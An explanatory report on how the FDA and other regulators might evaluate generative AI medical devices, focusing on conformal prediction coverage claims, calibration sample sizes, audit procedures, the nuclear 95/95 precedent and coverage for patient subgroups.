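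The company would fix its methods and acceptance criteria beforehand, and the people judging the answers would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. In a passage that Innolitics quotes, the FDA writes that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (a large language model). Innolitics takes this to mean that the agency would accept an independent, qualified language model as a judge. This option is attractive because a company can't afford to have a panel of doctors read every answer. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare*, a 2025 paper, divides evaluation into benchmarking, human evaluation and model-based evaluation, and presents the choice among them as a trade-off between rigour, practicality and scale.

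### Calibration, uncertainty and deferral

The FDA lists S.3 under safety, separately from clinical proficiency. A device that usually gives good answers could presumably still fail S.3 if it is confident in its wrong ones. Innolitics describes S.3 briefly and mentions no metric or pass mark, so it is worth working out what prediction sets could contribute.

A model is normally called calibrated when its stated confidence matches its results. About 80% of the answers it labels 80% certain should be correct. Conformal prediction does not establish this, even though it uses a "calibration set". A developer could reach the target coverage with a badly calibrated model and would need a separate test to show that the model's stated confidence was reliable.

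Outdated information is a more serious problem. Suppose a medical society changes its preferred drug for a condition after the calibration questions were written, and the model and the answer key both still give the old drug. The prediction set contains only that drug and the software counts it as correct, so coverage looks excellent on the questions where false confidence is dangerous. More calibration questions from the same period would not help. Somebody has to notice that the recommendation has changed and correct the key.

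Contested questions may have no single right answer. If specialists are divided between two treatments, a set that lists both describes the situation well. But if the answer key names only one treatment, a set with that treatment alone gets the same credit as a set with both, so a developer who wanted small sets would have a reason to prefer the smaller one, even though it is overconfident.

Prediction sets fit most naturally with deferral. The device could answer when the set contains one diagnosis and pass the case to a clinician when it contains several. But the coverage guarantee does not carry over to the cases the device answers. Suppose a device reaches 90% coverage on 1,000 cases. It returns 600 sets with one diagnosis, of which 510 are correct, and 400 larger sets, of which 390 contain the correct diagnosis. If it defers on those 400, only 85% of its answers are correct.

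The FDA's outside advisers had raised the subject two years earlier. The minutes of *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) record the first meeting of the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee, in November 2024. According to RAPS, members wanted companies to describe the intended population and setting of a generative AI device and to provide uncertainty estimates for the data and the model. A coverage figure could be one such estimate, but many weaker estimates could also qualify.

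### Clinical confirmation and sample sizes

Benchmarks may not predict how a device performs with real users, so the FDA would add evidence from clinical settings. Innolitics gives five forms of it, in rising order of rigour and patient exposure:

- retrospective evaluation, in which the company runs the device on past patients' data
- shadow deployment, in which the device runs during live care but nobody treating the patient sees its output
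- standardised patient interactions, in which trained actors play patients
- clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge the device's output on real cases
- a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial

The FDA does not expect every device to need the last of these. Shadow deployment is particularly useful for measuring coverage because the cases come from the place where the hospital will use the device, and the hidden output can't influence the diagnosis that later serves as the reference standard. Retrospective records are cheaper, but they contain only the tests that doctors ordered. Actors are useful for seeing whether a conversation goes wrong, but a coverage figure from scripted cases would apply only to the scripts. Only a prospective study in which clinicians see the sets can show whether the sets improve their decisions.

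For open-ended answers, the FDA is considering comparing a device's output with a clinical reference standard, the consensus of a qualified panel, or the output of a typical clinician. WSGR reports that the device could also be judged together with the clinician as a team, or compared with the care patients would otherwise get, which may be none. The choice of comparison could change whether a given coverage rate is acceptable. If emergency physicians list the correct diagnosis in 85% of cases, a device with 90% coverage compares well, unless its lists are twice as long as theirs. Digital Health Insights considers the comparison a conundrum because human clinicians face no strict numerical limit on errors.

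The FDA concedes that these kinds of studies may not have the usual effectiveness endpoints, and in Question 12 it asks how companies should choose sample sizes. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation expert at a law firm, calls this the main challenge in clinical confirmation. Lenz also finds a gap at an earlier step, because acceptance criteria should follow from the designers' goals and the FDA does not discuss how to specify those goals for a device whose outputs vary.

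A coverage claim would answer both points for devices that choose from a list. The target coverage is a design specification, and each case is either a hit or a miss, so standard formulas give the sample size. Suppose the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for coverage has to exceed 90%, and the company wants an 80% chance of passing. The study then needs roughly 180 independent cases if true coverage is 95%, and about 1,300 if it is 92%. The formulas help much less when each case is a 30-turn conversation and the clinicians disagree about half of the turns.

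### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

In Question 18 the FDA asks whether it could "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for stronger monitoring once the device is on sale. This uncertainty is the regulator's doubt about the device, whereas S.3 concerns doubt about a particular answer.

The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring. The company could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs, and watch for drift, a gradual decline in performance as patients, data or components change. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring and how to evaluate them.

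Innolitics argues strongly for allowing a smaller study before sale in exchange for monitoring afterward, which its founder had proposed to the advisory committee in 2024. It says that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues for as long as the device is in use and catches failures that nobody predicted. These are good arguments for monitoring but weaker ones for a smaller study beforehand, because patients treated before monitoring detects a problem are harmed by the delay.

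With coverage, a regulator can calculate how much uncertainty it accepts by leaving some data collection until after sale. Suppose a study before sale finds the correct answer in 186 of 200 prediction sets, or 93%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 96%. After 2,000 monitored cases with the same coverage, it would run from about 92% to 94%. A regulator that requires at least 90% coverage could refuse the device until the company had the larger sample, or allow its sale while the larger sample is collected. Allowing sale first makes sense only if someone establishes the correct answer in those 2,000 cases. A hospital that logs the prediction sets without following up the patients can measure the sets' size but not their coverage.

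Lenz doubts that the FDA would do this. FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to make up for some uncertainty about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. Lenz also thinks some of the proposed controls after sale may require new legal powers.

### Changes to the model

Many language model devices run on a model that another company hosts and updates, so a device can change without any action by its manufacturer. The FDA is considering a range of controls, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The lightest would have the manufacturer document a change in its own quality system, and the strictest would require the FDA's authorisation before the manufacturer makes the change.

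One option between these is a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. Covington notes that the FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, before Congress had authorised them or the agency had written guidance.

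A plan of this kind would suit conformal prediction well, since recalibration follows a fixed procedure. The manufacturer might commit to computing a new cut-off from 1,000 recent cases whenever the underlying model changes, measuring coverage on another 1,500, and releasing the update only if the lower confidence bound on coverage exceeds 90%. The plan would also need to limit the size of the prediction sets.

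The recipe works only if the manufacturer knows that the model has changed. The FDA asks how companies could detect changes by an outside supplier, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible methods. The agency also suggests a voluntary confidential file in which a developer would describe its model's architecture, training data and known failures in healthcare, along with commitments to announce updates. Device companies could refer to the file with permission. The FDA recognises that model developers have little incentive to disclose all this.

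### Earlier guidance and research

The FDA published recommendations for AI devices generally before it turned to generative AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, covers what companies should put in a marketing submission and how they should manage a device over its life. The appendices give advice on usability studies and include an example of a model card, a short standard summary of what a model is for and how well it performs. A model card would be an obvious place to publish coverage, set sizes and the population on which they were measured.

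The two main US device industry associations asked the FDA to revise its draft guidance, according to RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*. They wanted recommendations that distinguished between types of AI device, because the draft concentrates on complex systems and neglects simpler ones. The FDA's laboratories also research how to quantify the uncertainty of AI devices. This research may shape later guidance, but companies cannot treat it as a statement of what reviewers will accept.

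### The comments

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the agency received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, lists patients, healthcare providers and device companies among the commenters.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest US business federation, wants a lighter and more predictable version of the plan. In its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports using the two scales to decide what evidence a device needs, but not as a new system of classes. It complains that companies and reviewers lack a consistent basis for placing a device on the grid, and it fears that a small difference in wording could lead to a large difference in requirements. It also objects to treating every tool for patients as riskier, arguing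 that information to discuss at a later appointment differs from an instruction to change a dose now.

The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests general, human-like ability. It would have companies show how a device performs at defined tasks, where it is unreliable and what uncertainties remain. The business lobby's position is the better fit for coverage here, because coverage makes no sense as a measure of general competence. It would also make it harder for a company to sell one device for all medical questions.

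Healthcare providers were more concerned with who should be responsible for the devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their products. Makers can best evaluate the model itself, but they can't measure coverage in use without patient outcomes, which only the hospital sees. The American Medical Association called for oversight in proportion to risk, according to its own announcement.

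The Coalition for Health AI took nearly the opposite view from Innolitics on the trade-off between evidence before sale and monitoring after it. It urged the FDA both to keep rigorous review before sale and to strengthen monitoring afterward, Targeted News Service reports.

These divisions are not new. Healthcare Dive reported that the FDA received more than 100 comments when it asked earlier how to monitor AI devices in use. Patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and device companies wanted the agency to keep to its existing rules. According to RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*, the device industry association AdvaMed had also opposed using outside laboratories to oversee generative AI, arguing that they might duplicate the FDA's work and lack the context to judge a product properly.

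The FDA has nevertheless asked again about outside bodies, which might hold secret test data or carry out part of the assessment. The case for using them to test coverage is strong, because a company that can see the test questions can adjust its model or cut-off until the coverage figure looks right. Secret questions would prevent that, but AdvaMed's objection would still apply if the questions came from patients unlike the device's own.

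### What the FDA has authorised

Public accounts of what the FDA has authorised conflict. In September 2026, MedTech Dive wrote that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, cites a clearance granted to the company UpDoc on 23 December 2025 (K253281) as proof that a language model function can be cleared through the 510(k) route.

The disagreement may be about definitions. According to Innolitics, UpDoc uses a language model to converse with the patient, while a fixed protocol in the software determines the medical decisions and a clinician supervises. Someone could reasonably call this either a generative AI device or a conventional device with a conversational front end. Neither account describes a cleared product that generates free-text answers to open-ended medical questions, so UpDoc's clearance is a poor precedent for one.

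It does suggest that a company might get a language model through review now by having fixed rules make the medical decision. The company can test those rules in the ordinary way, and the language model's main job is to understand the patient correctly. Coverage could still be useful for that narrower job. If a patient says "I took fourteen, no, forty", the software could return both numbers as a prediction set and ask the patient which is right.

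### Europe, the UK, South Korea and international standards

The EU's AI Act contains the legal wording closest to a coverage guarantee. It requires companies to test high-risk AI systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. Companies must also state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. AI medical devices generally count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them under EU device law.

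A company could meet the Act's wording with a statement such as "coverage of at least 90%, with 95% confidence, among adults with chest pain in emergency departments", or with a plain accuracy figure. The Act does not mention conformal prediction or coverage and sets no threshold, so the choice of metric and number falls first to the manufacturer and then to whoever assesses the device.

The Act originally applied its high-risk rules to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest, and a month later it proposed leaving most of these requirements to device law instead. Under the second proposal, the phrase about probabilistic thresholds might never bind device manufacturers directly.

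The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency addressed language models in 2023, mainly to explain which ones it regulates. A model that a company develops or adapts for a medical purpose is likely to count as a medical device, while a general-purpose model sold without medical claims is unlikely to. The agency has since run a scheme called AI Airlock, in which companies work with it on the problems of testing AI devices.

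South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety issued a guideline on the approval of generative AI medical devices in January 2025, 19 months before the FDA's discussion paper.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a technical specification, TS 25223, for quantifying uncertainty in AI systems. Such a document has no legal force by itself, but regulators often recognise standards instead of writing their own test methods. If they recognised this one, a company could cite an agreed procedure for measuring coverage. The regulator would still have to decide how much coverage is enough for a given use.

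## Theory: what the guarantee promises after one calibration, and how to audit it

The theorem behind a 90% coverage claim averages over new cases and all the calibration sets a company might have drawn. But a company normally draws one calibration set, computes one cut-off and sells the result to every customer. If that set happened to contain too many easy questions, the cut-off will be too strict and later patients will get prediction sets that are too small. Those patients get calibration-conditional coverage, which is the coverage a system has in use given the particular calibration set that fixed its cut-off.

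### How much luck one calibration involves

For any score $s$, let $F(s)$ be the share of all future cases in which the correct answer scores $s$ or less. A system with cut-off $s$ then has coverage $F(s)$. If the scores are continuous, so that no two tie, applying $F$ to the $n$ calibration scores turns them into $n$ random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model. The cut-off is the $k$th smallest score, so the system's coverage $C$ is the $k$th smallest of those numbers. It follows a Beta distribution:

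$$C \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k), \qquad k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

The mean of this distribution is $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$, as the headline theorem requires. Its spread shrinks slowly, so a company needs about four times as many cases to halve it. At a 90% target, the formula gives these results:

| Calibration cases | Coverage that 5% of calibrations fall below | Coverage that 5% of calibrations exceed | Chance of coverage below 90% |
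|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 77.4% | 98.1% | 42% |
| 99 | 84.7% | 94.4% | 46% |
| 999 | 88.4% | 91.5% | 49% |

Collecting more cases makes any shortfall smaller, but as the last column shows, it does not make a company more likely to reach 90%, because the distribution stays centred close to the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that ties between scores can only raise coverage, so the Beta distribution is a worst case when ties occur.

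Engineers have had the same problem with simulations of aircraft parts, where data are expensive. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 100-case calibration 10,000 times with a coverage target of 90%. Around 46% of the resulting systems had coverage below 90%, and around 10% were below 86%.

These results apply only to split conformal prediction. Full conformal prediction, which retrains the model for every candidate answer, has the same average guarantee, but its coverage after one round of training can be far worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score for which, at a 90% target and with plenty of data, nearly 10% of training sets produce a system with zero coverage. The average guarantee allows such a score, though no sensible developer would use it.

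### The case against relying on the average

Kladny and colleagues argue that the average guarantee assumes a procedure hospitals cannot follow. To benefit from the average, a developer would have to recalibrate on an entirely new calibration set before each round of use. In practice, developers calibrate once or at long intervals.

They demonstrated the problem on microscope images of colon tissue, which a model sorted into nine types. After training the model on 10,000 images, they drew many separate calibration sets of between 10 and 200 images and measured the coverage each one produced against a target of 90%. Of the calibration sets with 10 images, 19% gave coverage below 85%. None of the sets with 200 images did. Average coverage was above 90%, as the theorem predicts.

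The Beta formula gives almost the same figures. With 10 cases, the cut-off is the largest score, so coverage is below 85% only if all ten scores fall in the lowest 85% of the score distribution, which has probability $0.85^{10}$, or 19.7%. With 200 cases, the probability of coverage below 85% is about 1.5%. Because the calculation uses only ranks, it also applies to a language model answering medical questions, and a developer can do it before collecting any data.

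Kladny and colleagues know that a stronger guarantee exists for a single calibration, but consider it useful only with very large calibration sets. That seems too pessimistic for exam questions, which developers can collect by the thousand, but it is fair for rare diseases, where 50 confirmed cases may take years to find. With 50 cases, about 11% of calibrations would give coverage below 85%. Kladny and colleagues also say their criticism does not generally apply to some related methods, including risk-controlling prediction sets.

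### A claim with two numbers

The usual fix is to state a minimum coverage and the confidence that a single calibration achieves it. "At least 95% coverage with 95% confidence" means that at least 95% of the calibration sets a company might draw would produce a system with at least 95% coverage.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out when a cut-off supports such a claim. Coverage is too low only if the cut-off lies below the true $1-\alpha$ point of the scores, which means that at most $n-k$ calibration scores lie above that point. The claim therefore holds with confidence $1-\delta$ if

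$$P\big(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le n-k\big)\le\delta,$$

where $\text{Bin}(n,\alpha)$ is the number of events in $n$ independent trials when each has probability $\alpha$.

To guarantee at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence from the same 999 exam questions, the developer has to use the 915th smallest score as the cut-off instead of the 900th, which raises average coverage to 91.5%. With 99 questions, the developer would need the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, and average coverage would be 95%. With 19 questions, the developer would have to include every option. Vovk also gives a simpler formula, but calls it "somewhat crude". For the 999 questions, it would raise average coverage to about 94%, making the sets larger than necessary.

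The same condition gives the smallest usable calibration set. The most cautious cut-off a developer can take from the data is the largest score, which leaves no scores above it. The condition then becomes

$$(1-\alpha)^n\le\delta.$$

For 95% coverage with 95% confidence, the minimum is 59 cases, because $0.95^{59}$ is 0.048, while $0.95^{58}$ is 0.051, slightly above the 0.05 limit. For 99% coverage with the same confidence, the minimum is 299.

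A company that stops at the minimum has to accept larger prediction sets. All the calibrations below support a claim of 95% coverage with 95% confidence:

| Calibration cases | Scores allowed above the cut-off | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 98.3% |
| 93 | 1 | 97.9% |
| 124 | 2 | 97.6% |
| 999 | 38 | 96.1% |

Average coverage above 95% is the price of uncertainty about the cut-off, and the company pays it by including more wrong answers.

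Statisticians had this result long before conformal prediction. In 1941 Samuel Wilks showed how to use ranked measurements to build a tolerance interval, a range that contains at least a stated share of a population with a stated confidence. If a factory measures 59 bolts chosen at random, it can be 95% confident that at least 95% of its bolts are no wider than the widest of the 59. Vovk explains in an appendix how the two-part guarantee follows from this older theory.

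The two-part claim needs a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues require the cases to be independent draws from one distribution. If the 999 questions concerned only 100 patients, and the model tended to get all of a patient's questions right or all of them wrong, the calibration set would provide little more information than 100 independent cases.

The confidence figure is also an average, taken over calibrations. If 200 companies each calibrated this way with no safety margin, about ten would sell a system whose coverage was below the stated minimum. Most of those shortfalls would be small. With 59 cases and a 95% minimum, the chance that coverage is below 90% is 0.2%.

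### The nuclear precedent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has accepted claims of this form for more than 20 years. A power company must show that a reactor's emergency cooling would work if a coolant pipe broke. Engineers can't test this by breaking pipes in working reactors, so they simulate the accident many times with different values for uncertain inputs, such as the size of the break. According to NRC guidance, they must quantify the uncertainty in a realistic simulation and show a "high probability" that the results stay within safety limits. The regulation does not set a numerical threshold for that probability.

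NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation for WCAP-16009-P, Revision 0* (2004) approved a method from the reactor company Westinghouse that uses 95% probability with 95% confidence (95/95). The method takes 124 simulation runs. A single output would need 59, but the NRC sets limits on three: the peak temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel, the worst oxidation at any one point on them, and oxidation across the whole core. Each may reach its highest value in a different run, so covering all three takes as many runs as covering one output with a cut-off that leaves two scores above it. According to *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, the approach became popular in the industry because it is simple and fits established regulatory frameworks.

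The approval covered only large pipe breaks in specified reactor designs and only one frozen version of the simulation code. The NRC would have to review any revision of the method as a new method. For each plant, the NRC would also confirm that the company had a process to keep the simulation's inputs consistent with how the plant actually ran.

A condition on the successor to this method is even more relevant to conformal prediction. Before running the analysis, engineers must declare and document its inputs and its random seeds, the numbers that determine which random values the computer draws. They may never change the seeds afterwards. If they change the inputs to meet the limits, they must tell the NRC what they changed and why, and supply the preliminary results that led to the change. *Adaptation of the FULL SPECTRUM LOCA (FSLOCA) Evaluation Methodology* (Kobelak, Barber and colleagues,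 2024), a Westinghouse report, summarises this condition and applies the rule on seeds to a new type of calculation. A later safety evaluation by NRC staff cites the accepted version of the report.

Without the rule on seeds, engineers could repeat the runs until the answer suited them. Pal and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, call it a "remarkable weakness" of the 95/95 method that a repeated analysis can easily produce a higher limit. With two batches of 59 runs, the second has an even chance of a higher maximum than the first. The danger for a regulator is a repeat that produces a lower limit. One batch has about a 5% chance of a maximum too low to support the claim, but an engineer who ran ten batches and submitted the lowest maximum would have a 39% chance of submitting one that was too low.

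The NRC's own advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had a different objection to the successor method. For small breaks, the method finds the most dangerous break size and studies the uncertainty at that size, but for larger breaks it draws the size at random along with the other inputs. The committee's *Topical Report WCAP-16996-P, Volumes I, II and III, Revision 1* (2016) warned that the random draw leaves the statistics "diluted by the non-limiting breaks", so the confidence in the worst case is not well defined. The committee still accepted the method, partly because large breaks have no single worst size. Marginal coverage similarly mixes easy and hard patients, and a separate claim for each patient group would need its own sample.

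This history is a good precedent for two-part claims and for rules about declaring the analysis in advance, but it gives much weaker support for the number 95. NRC staff considered 95% high enough because the calculation already assumes a serious accident and the failure of a safety component. A diagnostic system with 95% coverage would leave out the right answer for one patient in 20 during ordinary use.

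The reactor calculation also has two advantages over a medical one. A computer draws the runs independently, whereas nobody can guarantee that patients are independent, and the limits on temperature and oxidation are fixed, like the margins for glucose monitors. Even so, the NRC did not rely on the statistics alone. Much of the 14-step procedure it followed in its review concerned whether the simulation represented the reactor well enough. For a language model, the equivalent would be checking that the calibration cases resemble the intended patients and that the answer key is right.

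### Coverage without information

A useless system can still satisfy the two-part claim. For five-option questions, a system could ignore the question and list all five options with 95% probability, and none otherwise. Its coverage would be exactly 95%, but a doctor would learn nothing from it.

Conformal prediction can produce almost exactly this system. Suppose the developer gives each question one random number and uses it as the nonconformity score for all five options. The set then contains either all five options or none, and the proof of coverage still applies. Vovk therefore treats validity (enough coverage) and efficiency (small sets) as separate goals.

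The random system is easy to detect from its average set size, which is 4.75 of the five options. A mixed system is harder to detect. Suppose 60% of questions are easy and the system answers each with a single correct option. On the other 40%, it lists all five options seven times out of eight and none otherwise. Coverage is again 95%, and the average set contains 2.35 options. The system never narrows the choice to two or three diagnoses, although the average could suggest that it usually does. A coverage claim should therefore include the share of sets of each size, from empty to all five options.

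Besides reporting the abstention rate, the company should fix the rule for abstaining before anyone sees the results. Suppose a system has 100 misses in 1,000 cases. If the company then finds a rule that withholds answers in 100 cases, 50 of them misses, coverage among the remaining 900 rises from 90% to 94.4%. The system is no better at diagnosis, and the rule may not work as well on the next 1,000 patients.

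### What an audit would involve

Coverage measured on the 999 calibration questions from the earlier example would be 90.1% for any model, good or bad. The audit therefore needs a second set of labelled cases from the intended patients, which an outside body should keep sealed until the company has committed itself.

That commitment would be a dated file. It would name the model version, prompt and any search tools, and give the score, α, the numerical cut-off and the rule for abstaining. It would also give the number of test cases and the result that counts as a pass, including a limit on set size. The company should say in advance how it will count software errors and unanswered questions, because those are easy to exclude later.

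The outside body would then run the frozen system once. To claim at least 95% coverage with 95% confidence, the company needs 59 test cases with no misses, 93 with at most one or 124 with at most two, the same numbers as for calibration. Vovk notes that the two-part guarantee closely resembles the one from a held-out test, except that the test uses the actual number of misses instead of the expected number. A company therefore gains little statistically by relying on the theorem instead of testing. Unlike the theorem, the test also catches coding errors and a calibration set drawn from the wrong patients.

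The smallest test is rarely a good choice, because a system with 97% coverage would pass the 59-case test only 17% of the time. As calculated earlier, a system with true coverage of 92% has about an 80% chance of showing, on 1,300 cases, that its coverage exceeds 90%. But if the company aims for 92% and calibrates on 999 cases, its true coverage may be somewhat higher or lower, which reduces the chance of passing to about 71%.

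Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues recommend calculating the confidence interval around measured coverage with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities, because the usual approximation is unreliable for rates close to 100%. According to *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026), the noise from a finite test set becomes negligible only at about a million cases, and no clinical study will have that many.

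Recording the model version is harder when another company hosts the model. The auditor could ask the system the same 50 questions at the start and end of the test and compare the probabilities to look for a change in the model. The auditor should also keep the raw outputs, so that someone else can rebuild every prediction set using the cut-off. Under a rule like the NRC's, a new model version or prompt would need a new audit. Repeated checks on an unchanged system raise separate statistical problems.

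The rule companies are most likely to be tempted to break is the ban on re-splitting the data. Suppose a company has 199 labelled cases, picks 99 at random for calibration at a 90% target, and tests the system on the other 100. To claim coverage of at least 90% with 95% confidence, it can have at most four misses in the test. A single split passes about 8% of the time. If the company shuffles the same 199 cases and tries again, up to 20 times, its chance of at least one pass is 81%.

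On average, the best of the 20 splits would show 96.7% coverage, but the same system would have about 93.3% coverage on new patients. Part of the improvement over 90% is real, because the best split tends to have a more generous cut-off. The remaining 3.4 points come from chance in which cases landed in the test half. A reader who saw only the best split could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

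Trying different prompts can be worse, because the whole improvement may be luck. Suppose a company tests 20 prompts, each on separate cases and each with true coverage of exactly 90%. If each test has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one prompt passes is 64%. A related problem is that the coverage guarantee no longer holds if a developer calibrates two models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers to explain why in an exercise. The chosen model's scores are likely to look better on the calibration set than on new questions, which makes the cut-off too strict.

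Developers have to experiment, but they can do it on other data before they file the commitment. If a company wants several attempts at the sealed test, it can declare the number in advance and meet a stricter standard on every attempt. For 20 attempts, the simplest correction divides the 5% error allowance by 20. A test with no misses would then need 117 cases instead of 59, and each attempt would need fresh cases. As with the NRC's rule on changed inputs, the company would also have to hand over the results of failed attempts.

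## Theory: coverage on average and coverage for particular patients

A hospital tests a diagnostic system on two groups of patients. The larger group makes up 90% of its patients, and the prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 97% of them. For the other 10%, the figure is 77%. Overall coverage is

$$0.90\times 0.97+0.10\times 0.77=0.95,$$

so the company can truthfully claim 95%. Yet the system leaves out the right diagnosis for nearly a quarter of the smaller group, against 3% of the larger one. Calibrating on more cases would not fix this, and a two-part claim of coverage with confidence would not reveal it, because both concern the average over all patients.

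Coverage in a particular group of patients can be far below the average. A claim of 95% coverage allows misses in 5% of all cases, even if they all fall in one group. If that group made up 10% of patients, its coverage would be 50%, and if it made up 5%, its coverage would be zero. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are accurate for 95% of patients overall but might never be accurate for anyone under 25.

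### Four meanings of coverage

Write $X$ for everything the system knows about a patient, $Y$ for the correct answer and $C(X)$ for the prediction set. A claim of 95% coverage could then mean any of the following, with $1-\alpha$ equal to 0.95:

| Type of coverage | Requirement | Patients it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | $P(Y\in C(X))\ge 1-\alpha$ | Everyone |
| Group-conditional | $P(Y\in C(X)\mid X\in G)\ge 1-\alpha$ for each listed group $G$ | Members of the group |
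| Answer-conditional | $P(Y\in C(X)\mid Y=y)\ge 1-\alpha$ for each answer $y$ | Those whose correct answer is $y$ |
| Fully conditional | $P(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x)\ge 1-\alpha$ for almost every $x$ | Those with exactly the record $x$ |

Split conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, which is coverage on average across patients. A patient who hears "95% certain" probably takes it to apply to people with the same age, history and symptoms, which would require full conditional coverage.

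### Why no method can guarantee coverage for each individual

Without assumptions about the data, a system can achieve full conditional coverage only by returning sets too large to be useful. Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved this in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* for numerical predictions such as blood pressure, where the range would have to be infinitely long. Vovk adapted their argument to systems that choose from a list.

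Suppose a patient with chest pain has a record $x$ that no other patient shares exactly, and that, over repeated calibrations, the system leaves pneumonia out of this patient's set more than 5% of the time. A second population could be identical except that anyone with record $x$ has pneumonia. A calibration set from either population will almost never contain that record, so the system behaves the same way in both. In the second population, it therefore leaves out pneumonia more than 5% of the time for someone who certainly has it, which breaks the guarantee.

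A guarantee without assumptions has to hold in every population, including the second. The system must therefore include pneumonia at least 95% of the time, and the same argument applies to every other option. With five options, the average set contains at least $5\times 0.95=4.75$ of them. The useless system in the previous section, which listed all five options 95% of the time regardless of the question, has exactly this average set size. Vovk points out that such a system satisfies the requirement, so no one can prove a higher bound.

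The proof has an exception for records that recur. A form with three yes/no questions, for example, would produce only eight possible records, so a developer could calibrate on each one separately. But if a particular typed note would turn up once in a million patients, 999 calibration cases have only about one chance in 1,000 of including it. By the same argument, the system must then still include each option about 94.9% of the time.

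Another option is to make assumptions about the data. Vovk cites a method that achieves full conditional coverage when the outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus normally distributed noise. Lei and Wasserman show that if the distribution is smooth enough, coverage for each individual approaches the target as the amount of data grows. But it is hard to see how a regulator would check such assumptions for a language model reading clinical notes, and much of conformal prediction's appeal was that it avoided them.

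Barber and colleagues weakened the requirement from coverage for every individual to 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however the group is defined. A crude way to achieve this is to run ordinary conformal prediction at 99.5%. Misses then affect at most 0.5% of all patients, and even if they all fell in one group of 10%, that group would still have 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better.

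The reason is clearest when the patient's record determines the diagnosis. One possible group then consists of every patient the system misses, plus enough others to make up 10% of all patients. That group has 95% coverage only if the misses are at most 5% of it, or 0.5% of all patients. A useful guarantee therefore has to name its groups in advance.

### Separate calibration for each group

The simplest way to protect named groups is to calibrate for each one separately. Vovk gives the example of a system that makes errors for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both could object to calling its error rate 5%. With separate calibration, the developer sorts the cases by sex, computes a cut-off for each group and applies the one for the new patient's sex. The rank argument then holds within each group.

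In the chest pain example, a single cut-off of 0.85 included pulmonary embolism and collapsed lung in the set. Suppose the model does worse on patients over 80, so they have their own cut-off of 0.95. A patient over 80 with the same five probabilities would get a set of four diagnoses, leaving out only the strained muscle. This set is more likely to contain the correct diagnosis than the one from the shared cut-off, but it helps the doctor less, so a model with equal coverage across age groups can still be less useful for older patients.

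The main cost is data. Suppose a regulator wants at least 99% coverage, with 95% confidence, in each of 20 groups. A single calibration at that standard needs at least 299 cases, so the company needs at least

$$20\times 299=5{,}980$$

labelled cases. If one of the groups makes up only 1% of patients, the company would have to go through about 29,900 consecutive patients to find 299 members of it.

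The 5,980 cases support 20 claims separately, but the chance that all 20 are true could be as low as 36%. To be 95% confident in the whole list, the company could divide the 5% error allowance by 20, which would require 597 cases per group, or 11,940 in total.

At the minimum of 299 cases, the cut-off is the largest calibration score in the group. If an independent auditor then tests another 299 patients and allows no misses, the system passes only when the largest of all 598 scores is in the calibration half, which has a probability of one half. The probability of passing in all 20 groups is about one in a million. A company that expected such an audit would need far more data than the minimum, or a much better model.

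### Groups that overlap

A 78-year-old woman who speaks little English belongs to at least three groups that a regulator might name. Separate calibration can't handle overlapping groups, so the developer would have to divide patients by every combination of groups. Four age bands, two sexes and five first languages are only 11 groups, but they make 40 combinations.

Barber and colleagues suggest computing a cut-off for every group and using the most cautious one that applies to the patient. This works, but Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) write in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* that it can be slow to compute and can produce much larger sets than necessary. Their own method gives each group a number and sets a patient's cut-off by adding up the numbers for the groups the patient belongs to.

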